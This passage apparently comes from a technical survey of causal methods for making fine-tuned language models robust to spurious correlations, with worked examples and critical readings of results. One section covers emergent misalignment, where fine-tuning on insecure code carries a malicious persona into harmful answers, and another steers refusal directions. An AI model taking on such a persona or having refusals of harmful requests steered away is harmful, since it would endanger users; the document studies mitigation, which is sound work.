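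The damage could be in the final layer or the encoder. Zhou and Zhu build on evidence that an ordinarily fine-tuned network still represents the genuine features well, so the problem is how the final layer weights them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) describes damage to the encoder. A new final layer starts with arbitrary weights, and the first updates change the encoder's features to fit them. The features change mostly for inputs like the training data. Features for other inputs stay as they were and no longer fit the final layer. The paper proves that, in directions the training data doesn't cover, fully fine-tuning an encoder with good pretrained features does worse than freezing it and training only a final layer. Training the final layer first and then fine-tuning everything gave better accuracy both in-distribution and OOD.

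### Three ways to adjust for a confounder

Neither explanation gives a way to tell a genuine feature from a spurious one. Causal adjustment tries to do this by estimating P(Y | do(X = x)) from observational data.

Suppose a website has 1,000 reviews, and we want to estimate the effect of writing a long review on the chance that readers find it helpful. Book reviews tend to be longer, and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily, so the product category is a confounder.

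| Reviews | Number | Found helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Books, long | 400 | 80% |
| Books, short | 100 | 60% |
| Clothes, long | 100 | 50% |
| Clothes, short | 400 | 30% |

Readers found 74% of the long reviews helpful and 36% of the short ones, a difference of 38 points. Within each category, the difference is only 20 points.

**Back-door adjustment** compares reviews within each value of the confounder U, then averages over how common those values are:

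P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_u P(Y | x, u) · P(u)

Half the reviews are of books, so this gives (80% + 50%)/2 = 65% for long reviews and 45% for short ones. CAUSAL-REP's formula has the same form and uses an estimated hidden variable C.

**Inverse propensity weighting** reaches the same answer by reweighting individual reviews. The propensity P(x | u) is the chance that a review in category u has length x, and each review counts in inverse proportion to it:

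P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = (1/N) Σ_i [x_i = x] · y_i / P(x | u_i)

The bracket is 1 if review i has length x and 0 otherwise. Only 20% of clothes reviews are long, so each long one counts five times, while each long book review counts 1.25 times. The 50 helpful long clothes reviews then count as 250 and the 320 helpful long book reviews as 400. The total is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%.

**Front-door adjustment** works without a record of the category, but it needs a mediator M, a variable through which X has its whole effect on Y:

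P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(Y | m, x′) · P(x′)

Suppose length affects helpfulness only through practical advice, which appears in 75% of long reviews and 25% of short ones. Among reviews with advice, readers found 84% of the long ones and 66% of the short ones helpful. Without advice, the figures are 44% and 26%. Half of all reviews are long, so the inner sum is 75% with advice and 35% without. For long reviews the formula gives 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 35% = 65%, as before. The formula would give a wrong answer if the category directly affected how much advice people write, or if length influenced readers in any way other than through advice.

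The front-door formula appeals to people who work with pretrained models because they rarely know which variables to adjust for. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) treats the pretraining dataset as the confounder. Users of the pretrained model can't access that dataset, so they can't use back-door adjustment. The method instead inserts a mediator between image and caption.

### Comparing an encoder with its fine-tuned copy

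Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, apply this idea to text classification. They start from a graph in which the text X influences the label Y, and a hidden confounder U influences both. A new environment may change how U influences the text, but not how common each value of U is or how U and the text produce the label:

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) · P(u | x)

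Only the last factor, P(u | x), changes. In the example, 80% of long reviews are of books. On a new site where that share is 20%, readers would find 56% of long reviews helpful instead of 74%. Nobody knows the new share in advance, so Yu and colleagues replace P(u | x) with P(u), which turns the prediction into P(y | do(x)), or 65%. That is 9 points too high on the new site, compared with 18 for the old prediction, but 9 points too low on the original site. The adjusted prediction is a compromise that is more accurate than the old one only if the association weakens considerably or reverses.

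This graph alone doesn't allow anyone to compute P(y | do(x)), because U is hidden. Yu and colleagues therefore propose a more detailed graph, in which σ stands for the environment:

- Φ → C → Y
- S0 → R0 ← C → R1 ← S1 ← σ
- R1 ← U_S → Φ ← U_Φ → Y

| Variable | Role | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Pretrained view of the text | Sentence embedding from a frozen copy of BERT |
| R1 | Fine-tuned view of the text | Sentence embedding from a second copy, which trains on the labels |
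| C | Stable content that determines the label | 192 numbers computed from R0 or R1 |
| Φ | Low-level features | Average of the word vectors at BERT's input, passed through a small network |
| S0, S1 | Other influences on each view | None |
| U_S, U_Φ | Hidden confounders | None |

Yu and colleagues compute Φ by averaging the word vectors within each of ten stretches of text and then averaging the ten results. If the stretches are equally long, this equals the average of all the word vectors, so Φ is close to an unordered list of the words in the review.

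The effect is computable under four assumptions. The two views have nothing in common except C. The environment acts only on S1, which affects only the fine-tuned view. Φ influences the label only through C. And C can be recovered from either view, which relies on an earlier theorem about pairs of views that share content but differ in style. The result is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_Φ′ P(y | c, Φ′) · P(Φ′)

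This is the inner sum of the front-door formula, with Φ in place of length and C in place of advice. The outer sum disappears because the text fixes the value of C.

Training repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Fine-tune the second copy of BERT on the labels in the ordinary way.
2. Compute C from both views and penalize the squared difference between the two versions. An entropy term rewards variety, since otherwise C could satisfy the penalty by being the same for every text.
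3. Shuffle Φ among the texts in the batch, so that each text's C sits beside another text's Φ, and train a classifier to predict the label from the pair.

The frozen copy isn't needed after training. To classify a new text, the model computes its C, pairs it with Φ from other texts in 20 different shuffles, and averages the predictions. Training doesn't require group labels or more than one environment.

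### Reviews with planted suffixes

Yu and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classification, using 5,000 Amazon or Yelp reviews per class and holding out a fifth of them for validation. Following Veitch and colleagues, they added one of two suffixes to the words *the* and *and*. The suffix matched the label in 90% of training reviews, while in testing the share ranged from 90% down to 10%. In another experiment, they mixed reviews from both sites and added strings that named a source, such as "amazon.xxx".

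Besides ordinary fine-tuning, the comparison included two non-causal methods. SWA averages a network's weights over several points in training, and WISE averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs, which are close to accuracy because the classes are balanced.

| Method | Yelp, 90% match | Yelp, 10% | Amazon, 90% | Amazon, 10% | Source names, 90% | Source names, 10% |
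|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only, frozen BERT | 86.4 | 26.9 | 87.9 | 17.8 | 87.8 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.9 | 49.2 | 92.4 | 49.3 | 91.4 | 37.8 |
| WISE | 93.2 | 55.9 | 92.5 | 50.4 | 91.3 | 31.8 |
| SWA | 92.8 | 62.9 | 92.2 | 59.8 | 91.3 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 93.0 | 58.4 | 92.4 | 56.4 | 90.6 | 49.2 |

Causal fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 7 to 11 points when the association reversed, and trailed it by at most 0.8 points when the association held. But SWA beat causal fine-tuning on both suffix tests. On the source names, causal fine-tuning led SWA by 1.8 points at 10%, and the two were statistically indistinguishable at 70% and 50%. Yu and colleagues also made the planted suffixes four and eight times stronger and concluded that causal fine-tuning pulls ahead as the shift grows. It led at both strengths, but at a 10% match its lead shrank from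 1.3 points at four times the strength to 0.1 at eight times.

All of these models still depend heavily on the suffix. If the scores are accuracies, ordinary fine-tuning correctly classified about 44% of Amazon reviews with a misleading suffix, and causal fine-tuning about 52%. The gain also depends on training data being scarce, and at about 7,000 training reviews per class the difference between the two methods was no longer significant.

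Freezing BERT gave by far the worst OOD scores, so distorted features can't be the main problem in these tests. A linear layer can apparently read the suffix from BERT's original embedding more easily than the sentiment, and fine-tuning makes the sentiment easier to find.

### Does the adjustment explain the gain?

Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores below are for a 10% match.

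| Version | Yelp | Amazon | Source names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58.4 | 56.4 | 49.2 |
| C alone | 57.8 | 53.4 | 42.3 |
| C and the text's own Φ, no adjustment | 51.1 | 48.0 | 15.1 |
| Φ alone | 19.1 | 12.4 | 12.6 |

They take the drop in the third row as confirmation that adjustment helps. But the classifier in that version receives a word list containing the suffix, and a classifier that doesn't receive Φ avoids the problem just as well. A fairer comparison is with C alone, over which the full method gains 0.6 points on Yelp, 3.0 on Amazon and 7.0 on source names. That difference was not significant at the milder shifts of 70% and 50% in the source test.

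The frozen view matters. When Yu and colleagues used the fine-tuned embedding for both views, the score in the source test fell to 37.2, the level of ordinary fine-tuning. That version still shuffled Φ, so shuffling alone gives no improvement. The causal explanation is that comparing the views isolates C. A simpler explanation is that matching a frozen network keeps the fine-tuned one from drifting too far, which would also fit the success of SWA. Testing a plain penalty on the distance between the two embeddings would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

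Results from varying the layer used for Φ only mildly support the causal account. Over three runs, taking Φ from BERT's input gave 49.4 and taking it from the last layer gave 46.8, compared with 38.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain therefore remains even when Φ is not a low-level feature.

A more serious problem is that the printed training algorithm doesn't match the formula. The formula requires learning P(y | c, Φ) from each text's own C and Φ, then averaging over other texts' Φ. The algorithm shuffles Φ across texts before training the classifier. Each Φ then comes from an unrelated text and carries no information about the label, so the classifier can do no better than learn P(y | c) and ignore Φ. In the review example, that would mean predicting 79.5% for reviews with advice, where the adjustment gives 75%. If the code follows the printed algorithm, Φ acts as random noise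 during training, which can make a network more robust but doesn't remove confounding.

### Checking the graph

Yu and colleagues call their graph a "scaffold" for designing the training objective and don't claim that language follows it. The graph still has implications that can be tested with labelled data from a second environment. In the graph, the environment affects only S1 and, through it, R1, so the relations of Φ, C and R0 to the label should be the same in every environment.

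The published scores contradict all three. On Amazon reviews, the classifier using Φ alone fell from 89.8 to 12.4 as the match dropped from 90% to 10%. With C alone, the score fell from 92.2 to 53.4, so the learned C is not the stable content the graph describes. With R0, it fell from 87.9 to 17.8, not far above the 10 that a rule using only the suffix would get. The suffix is visible in both views, so making the views agree can't be relied on to remove it.

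Yu and colleagues say they deliberately planted the suffixes in a way that violates the graph. The experiments can therefore show that the method helps when its assumptions are false, but not that it helps because of those assumptions. Their description of Φ is also unclear. In the main text they describe it as a summary of cues that depend on the environment, but in an appendix they describe it as features common to all environments.

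Other assumptions would be difficult to test even with more data. Whether Φ affects the label only through C depends on hidden variables and on what counts as an intervention on a text's low-level features. The method is also meant for a single training environment, where a user couldn't run even the simpler checks.

### Propensity weights without group labels

Zhou and Zhu's Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) combines the dimension scores described earlier with propensity weights. They treat a biased dataset as an incomplete sample of a balanced one and weight each example's loss by 1/(K · P(s | y)). Here s is the example's value of the spurious feature, K is the number of values the feature can take, and P(s | y) is the share of texts with label y that have the value s.

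On MultiNLI, 16.3% of contradictions contain one of the four negation words. Each of these would get a weight of 3.1, and each of the other contradictions 0.6. Only 2.9% of neutral hypotheses contain a negation word, and each of these would get a weight of 17.2. After weighting, negated hypotheses carry half the weight in every class, so negation no longer predicts the label.

Those weights require annotations of the spurious feature. CCR avoids this by assuming that the shortcut works on the examples the first-stage model classifies correctly and fails on the ones it misclassifies. The quality of the weights then depends on how closely that model fits its training data. If it misclassified only 0.1% of a class, which is realistic for a fine-tuned BERT, each misclassified example would get a weight of 500, and many of those examples might be mislabelled. Zhou and Zhu acknowledge that a poor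 estimate leaves the loss biased.

CCR's worst-group accuracy was about 2 points above AFR's on both toxic comments and MultiNLI. JTT, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, scored 1.4 points below CCR on the comments. Group-DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the worst group's loss, scored 0.8 points below CCR on the comments and 2.5 points above it on MultiNLI. CCR's average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's, by 2.6 points on the comments and 1.7 on MultiNLI.

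The tuning may also have used group labels, which are needed to compute worst-group accuracy. Zhou and Zhu set the strength of the causal term separately for each dataset, from 0.1 to 3. On the rewritten Yelp reviews, they used the value that gave the highest worst-group accuracy in their own comparison.

The weights derived from propensity weighting weren't clearly better than other weights either, though the derivation offers a reason why reweighting works. On the Yelp reviews, CCR scored 88.7% with its own weights, 89.2% with AFR's and 88.3% with JTT's, and these scores are indistinguishable with one run each. Zhou and Zhu regard AFR and JTT as other ways of estimating the same propensities. Combining CCR's parts does seem to help. Decorrelating the dimensions and adding either the causal score or the weights gave 87.0%, while using all three gave 88.7%.

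### Masking an encoder layer by layer

*IMO* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) also trains on a single source without group labels, but it discards features instead of adjusting for them. Each dimension of a layer gets a learned weight and a learned threshold, and a mask zeroes the dimension if the weight's magnitude is below the threshold. A penalty pushes the thresholds up so that few dimensions survive. The method learns the top layer's mask first, freezes it, and then moves down one layer at a time. The final model is the stage that does best on held-out source data. An attention step also gives more weight to words whose surviving features match the top mask.

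The causal argument for sparsity is that once a model has the causes of the label, any other feature adds no information about the label, so dropping it reduces the penalty without changing the prediction error. This holds if the only other influence on the label is independent noise. With a hidden confounder, however, a spurious feature does add information about the label in the training data, and dropping it raises the error. Sparsity could even favour the spurious feature, because keeping one dimension that encodes a website's name adds less to the penalty than keeping many that encode shades of opinion.

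Feng and colleagues assume, as Wang and Jordan do, that labels have no effect on the text, an assumption that doesn't fit star ratings. They concede that the method can't recover the true graph.

They trained the encoder of BART, another pretrained model, on each of four sentiment datasets in turn and tested it on the other three, for a total of 12 transfers. The strongest baselines were GPT-3.5 with a few examples in its prompt and PDA, a prompt-based method for domain generalization.

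| Method | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of BART | 85.9 |
| PDA | 88.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.7 |
| Attention without masks | 89.0 |
| Masks without attention | 88.5 |
| Attention and a mask on the top layer only | 90.5 |
| Full IMO, top layer first | 91.8 |
| Same, bottom layer first | 73.3 |
| Same, all layers at once | 71.9 |

IMO beat GPT-3.5 by about 3 points, and by a similar margin on news topics (85.7 against 82.2 in F1). The ablations fit poorly with the causal argument, which doesn't specify the order in which to train the masks. Reversing the order lowered performance by over 18 points, three times the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Attention alone also helped slightly more than masks alone.

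One test supports the masks. Feng and colleagues inverted them and trained a classifier on the rejected features. After training on Yelp, it scored 89.0% on Yelp and 11.2 points lower on Twitter posts. The classifier using the selected features scored 95.9% on Yelp and only 4.3 points lower on Twitter. The selected features transfer better, whether or not they cause the label.

Like causal fine-tuning, IMO helped most when training data was scarce. With 1,000 Amazon reviews for training, IMO averaged 88.2% on the other datasets, compared with 68.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 3.6 million, the scores were 92.4% and 87.7%. Some of the 20-point gap with 1,000 reviews may come from a poorly trained baseline. The baseline scored 70.6% on Yelp, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 85.3% there after training on 3,400 film reviews.

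## Finding and removing spurious directions inside language models

IMO's masks switch off single dimensions of a layer, but a network rarely represents a property such as genre in one dimension, and more often represents it as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of dimensions. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a strict version of this idea, the linear subspace hypothesis, in which some linear subspace of a model's internal vectors contains all the information about a concept. If this holds for a spurious feature, we can remove it by subtracting the part of each vector that lies in that subspace.

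### Projecting out a direction

Suppose the two-dimensional embedding of a film review is the sum of a sentiment vector and a genre vector. The sentiment vector is (5, 0) for a positive review and (−5, 0) for a negative one. The genre vector is (3, 4) for a romantic comedy and (−3, −4) for a horror film. The genre direction, scaled to length 1, is v = (0.6, 0.8). Projection removes the component along v by replacing each embedding x with x − (x·v)v.

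| Review | Embedding | Amount along v | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, romantic comedy | (8, 4) | 8 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| Positive, horror | (2, −4) | −2 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| Negative, romantic comedy | (−2, 4) | 2 | (−3.2, 2.4) |
| Negative, horror | (−8, −4) | −8 | (−3.2, 2.4) |

The embedding now depends on sentiment but not on genre. The distance between positive and negative reviews of the same genre has shrunk from 10 to 8, because the genre and sentiment directions are not at right angles. In real embeddings, which also contain random variation, this smaller gap would make sentiment somewhat harder to detect.

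Projection removes more sentiment information when the direction comes from biased data. Suppose 90% of the romantic comedy reviews are positive and 90% of the horror reviews are negative. The average embeddings of the two genres are then (7, 4) and (−7, −4), so the line between them mixes genre with sentiment. Projecting it out halves the sentiment gap, from 10 to 5, and still leaves a genre gap of 4. Comparing only reviews with the same rating would recover the right direction.

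*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the kind of repeated removal that Joshi and colleagues applied to word overlap. Each round learns one direction from labelled examples and removes it, and the rounds continue until no linear classifier can predict the concept better than guessing. One round is rarely enough because many directions carry partial information about the same concept.

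The first experiment used the method to remove gender from word vectors. Before removal, a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as *he* and *she* reduced it only to 80.7%. However, a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after the learned directions were removed. The method therefore prevents a linear final layer from using the concept, but later nonlinear layers could still use it.

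Ravfogel and colleagues also predicted the sentiment of tweets while using the projection to remove information about whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy barely changed (76% to 75%). When 80% of the positive tweets came from one dialect group and 80% of the negative ones from the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the original classifier presumably reached 84% by using dialect. But 67% is well below the 75% left after projection on balanced data, so the method probably removed genuine information about sentiment too, even though each round compared only tweets with the same sentiment.

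Removing word overlap did similar damage, but this time because the label depends on what the overlapping words mean. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed properties such as the language of a court summary from document embeddings, using LEACE, a newer method designed to change embeddings as little as possible. The removal improved searches for similar documents, but the paper warns that erasure may also remove information that other tasks need.

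### Training an encoder to forget one concept

Instead of projecting a finished embedding, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, retrain the encoder. They continue BERT's pretraining with two extra classifiers attached. One detects the concept to forget, and the other detects a related concept to keep. The encoder minimizes

L = L_pretraining + L_keep − λ·L_forget

The minus sign trains the encoder to make the unwanted concept hard to detect, while the detector is still trained to detect it. In the biased example above, a political commentator uses harsher adjectives for some politicians than for others, so an encoder that loses information about adjectives might also lose information about the politicians. The term L_keep addresses this problem, and the causal graph determines which concepts it needs to protect.

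CausaLM is mainly meant to measure how much a concept influences a classifier. Feder and colleagues train one classifier on the original encoder and one on the altered encoder, then compare their predictions. For adjectives in reviews, they could check CausaLM's estimate by deleting every adjective. On balanced data, the deletions changed the predicted probabilities by 0.397, and CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. When adjectives were strongly correlated with sentiment, the change was 0.634 and the estimate was 0.603. Comparing reviews with and without the concept gave 0.01 on the balanced data and 0.126 on the correlated data.

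INLP substantially overestimated the effects of gender and race, possibly because it doesn't protect related concepts. CausaLM's average error of 0.026 was small compared with the effect of adjectives, but larger than the true effect of race in the balanced data (0.014).

### Two meanings of "causal"

CausaLM finds causes of a classifier's output, while most earlier methods look for causes of the label. Boilerplate text in a hospital's records has no influence on whether a patient is ill, but it can cause a classifier to predict illness. A symptom may be a reliable sign of the illness in every hospital and still have no effect on a classifier that ignores it.

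A classifier is more likely to stay accurate under distribution shift if it relies on features with a stable causal connection to the label. For example, a classifier that relies on a symptom should keep working at a new hospital as long as the illness still produces that symptom. Knowing which features cause the model's output, by contrast, helps people predict and control what the model will do. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on boilerplate can foresee that it will fail at a new hospital, or change its prediction by editing the record. To improve accuracy with this knowledge, they must also judge that symptoms are relevant to the illness and boilerplate is not.

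Whether to remove a direction depends on the same judgement. If the direction influences the output but has no real connection to the label, removing it should make the model more robust. If it also has a real connection to the label, as negation does, removing it fixes some errors but introduces others.

### Angles between concepts

In the two-dimensional example, projection removed some sentiment information because the directions were not at right angles. But a language model's training doesn't determine which directions are at right angles. The model gives the next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is a vector for the context and γ(y) a vector for the word. Stretching all the word vectors along one axis and shrinking the context vectors along it to match leaves every probability unchanged, but it can change the angles between vectors.

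Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose a measure of angle using a causal idea. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* show. Their causal inner product makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. For word directions u and v, the version they use is

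⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The formula rests on the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. Drawing words from ordinary text would not do, because text contains the spurious correlations that the method should avoid.

If the four points in the earlier example were word vectors, this product would be 0 for sentiment and genre, while the ordinary dot product of (5, 0) and (3, 4) is 15. The formula also gives a direction for steering the model, because multiplying the genre direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a multiple of (0, 1). Adding (0, 1) to a context vector favours romance words over horror words without favouring positive words over negative ones, whereas adding (0.6, 0.8) favours both romance words and positive words.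 But the new measure can't restore information that projection destroys. It would keep the sentiment gap at 10 but enlarge the random variation in the same proportion.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and estimated a direction for each from pairs of words such as *king* and *queen*. All but one concept had a consistent direction, and most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. Adding enough of the male-to-female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" made *queen* the most likely next word and removed *king* from the top five.

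The method is useful for robustness because it estimates a concept's direction from pairs of examples that differ only in that concept. If French text were mostly about men, a classifier trained to detect French could learn to detect men, but a direction built from pairs that differ only in language would not include gender. However, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no such pairs exist for a concept like truthfulness. The theory also covers only the model's final vectors, not its intermediate layers. Orthogonality between concept directions may be weak evidence for the theory, since *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that it appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

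### Blocking a correlation during fine-tuning

All the methods so far need someone to name the concept. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find it without labels. Their main case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and others described in 2025 after a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

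They attribute this to confounding. The dataset's builders asked a language model for code with hidden vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer might write it. That request determined both the task (insecure code) and a persona (someone with bad intentions), so every training example contained both. Fine-tuning then made the persona more likely on every topic. An experiment by Betley's group supports this account, since the broad misalignment did not appear when the same insecure code came with an educational purpose.

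The search for the persona uses the weights. In LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, the pretrained weight matrices stay fixed and training adds a small correction ΔW to each. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the persona pushes ΔW the same way in every example, while the task pushes it in many ways, since fixing a database query and handling a password require different code. The persona's pushes add up, so it should dominate the strongest single pattern in ΔW. In mathematical terms, this pattern consists of the top singular vectors u and v. They prove that, with enough data, the overlap between this pattern and the persona's true pattern is at least

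1 − 2m / (s√r)

where s is the average strength of the persona's push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of patterns over which the task spreads. If s is five times m and r is 25, the overlap is at least 0.92. If s equals m and r is 4, the guarantee is 0, which is no guarantee at all.

The requirement that s be much larger than m is hard to meet. It may hold for a malicious persona, which earlier safety training has suppressed, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for a shortcut such as negation in MultiNLI. Every matrix has a strongest pattern, so the method will return one even when that pattern is part of the task. The paper therefore recommends inspecting the pattern before removing anything.

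Their method for removal, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Extract u and v from each correction ΔW, then discard the corrections.
3. Fine-tune again from the start, subtracting from each gradient its component along the pattern uvᵀ.

Unlike projection, GRASP preserves the pretrained model's own use of the direction. Suppose the pattern corresponds to a single weight-matrix entry that pretraining set to 7. GRASP keeps the entry at 7 during fine-tuning, whereas projecting the direction out of the layer's output would also cancel the contribution of the 7.

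The first test used a coding model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the insecure code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and the percentage of code completions with a vulnerability, as a measure of task performance. CAFT is an earlier method that projects labelled directions out of the model's internal vectors during fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

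| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, version with least misalignment | 0.5 | not reported | 84.8 |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Same, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

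GRASP did best overall, and its result held up with more training, while misalignment returned with the labelled direction. The evaluation used 100 answers to each of eight questions, so there could still be a low rate of misalignment on other questions. More training also raises the task score, which may explain part of GRASP's lead over CAFT.

In the second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to give subtly bad medical advice. Misalignment on other topics fell from 2.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.5% with GRASP, and both models followed the medical task equally well (2.28 on a scale of 0 to 5). Projecting the same direction out of internal vectors during training left more misalignment than GRASP (1.3%) but gave a better task score (2.85). Projecting it out only when the model was in use reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused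 more questions. The score fell because the removed direction also carried content useful for the task, which required misleading advice.

The third test used financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics was 0.336 before fine-tuning, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP. The paper also reports better financial answers with GRASP, but only relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Their quality was 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so GRASP recovered about a quarter of the quality that ordinary fine-tuning had lost.

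### Directions that survive a changed correlation

With labels for both the concept and the environment, one can look for a direction that works across environments. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, argue that a single direction may not be enough, because a model may represent the same concept differently in different contexts. Their method, CARE, learns a shared direction w₀ and, for each environment z, a residual direction r_z at right angles to it. With h as the model's internal vector at the end of a text, the score for the concept is

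w₀·h + r_z·h + b

Training fits all the directions together. One part of the loss measures the error of the combined score, and another measures that of the residual alone, so that the residuals stay informative. An optional penalty, such as the one from IRM, makes the shared direction more stable. A user can then apply the shared direction alone, as in CARE(S), or add the residual when the environment is known, as in CARE(C).

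One task was to detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In training, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple phrases ("The grandfather") and 95% of plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. Another was to separate harmful from harmless requests. Its environments were plain and disguised wording. The test sets kept, removed or reversed the correlation between class and environment. The table gives percent accuracy on the reversed sets, where a rule based only on the environment would score 5. The difference in means is the direction from one class's average vector to the other's.

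| Task and model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | IRM | CARE(S) | CARE(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 layer 10 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Number, Gemma-2B | 6.0 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 12.8 |
| Number, Ministral-3B | 6.0 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 79.4 | 6.1 |
| Harm, Gemma-2B | 44.0 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B layer 10 | 24.0 | 33.6 | 29.5 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
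| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B layer 15 | 22.7 | 37.2 | 30.7 | 51.5 | 47.3 |

Removing the correlation produced a milder version of the same pattern. For number in GPT-2, CARE(S) scored 90.9% and logistic regression 56.6%, although both had scored above 93% with the correlation intact. In 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test set, one of the two versions of CARE had significantly the best accuracy. But the better version varied, and a user would have to choose one in advance. On Qwen, even the best score was close to chance or below it.

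The residuals probably help by absorbing the difference in label frequency between environments, so the shared direction can fit the differences within each one. This would explain why CARE(C) can fail so badly, since adding the residual brings back the association between relative clauses and plural subjects. It would also explain why training the shared direction before the residuals didn't work. The shared direction trained that way scored 13.0% on GPT-2 layer 10, compared with 84.5% for CARE(S).

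These tests put IRM at a disadvantage because it needs a spurious association that varies between environments, and here the environment is the spurious feature. A direction that gives each environment its own score can satisfy the IRM constraint without depending on the subject. A stronger comparison would have been ordinary training with equal weight on each combination of label and environment, which uses the same labels as CARE.

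CARE(S) also transferred to new data. After training on statements about eight groups of people, it detected toxic statements about five other groups more accurately than the alternatives in 11 of 15 comparisons. On a separate set of 400 harmful and harmless requests, it scored 79.7% with Gemma-2B, compared with 66.5% for the best other method.

Karlekar and colleagues then used the directions to change outputs, for example to make a model continue a singular subject with a plural verb. They divided the original continuation's probability per word piece by that of the opposite one. A ratio below 1 means the change worked. The table again shows results for the reversed test sets.

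| Task and model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CARE(S) | CARE(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 layer 10 | 0.31 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 3.71 |
| Number, Gemma-2B | 10.3 | 9.18 | 2.71 | 1.13 |
| Number, Ministral-3B | 0.27 | 57.9 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Harm, Gemma-2B | 0.044 | 0.81 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B layer 10 | 3.45 | 7.45 | 9.10 | 2.45 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B layer 15 | 2.20 | 5.38 | 2.76 | 0.76 |

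CARE had the lowest ratio in 19 of the 30 combinations, and the difference in means had the lowest in the other 11. A direction often did well at changing the model's outputs or at detecting the concept it was supposed to represent, but not both. On GPT-2, the difference in means changed the verb but detected grammatical number in only 6% of cases, while CARE detected number well but failed to change the verb. On Gemma-2B, CARE(C) was the most effective direction for changing refusals but one of the least accurate at detecting harm.

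### Predicting errors from the features a model uses

Knowing what inside a model causes its output can still help predict its errors under distribution shift. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A correct solution compares the price with each bound and then combines the results. To find where the model stores these intermediate results, they copied part of its internal state from one question into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed as the solution implies.

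Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the stored result from a new question and copies it in the same way into the model's runs on several questions the model has already answered correctly. If the outputs match what the model's usual solution implies, the model is probably using that solution on the new question, and the method predicts a correct answer. Otherwise it predicts an error.

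Changing details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The table shows how well three methods separated correct from incorrect answers after these changes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second method is a linear classifier trained to predict correctness from the internal vector at the end of the prompt.

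| Task and change | Model's own confidence (best version) | Linear classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which person received an object, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
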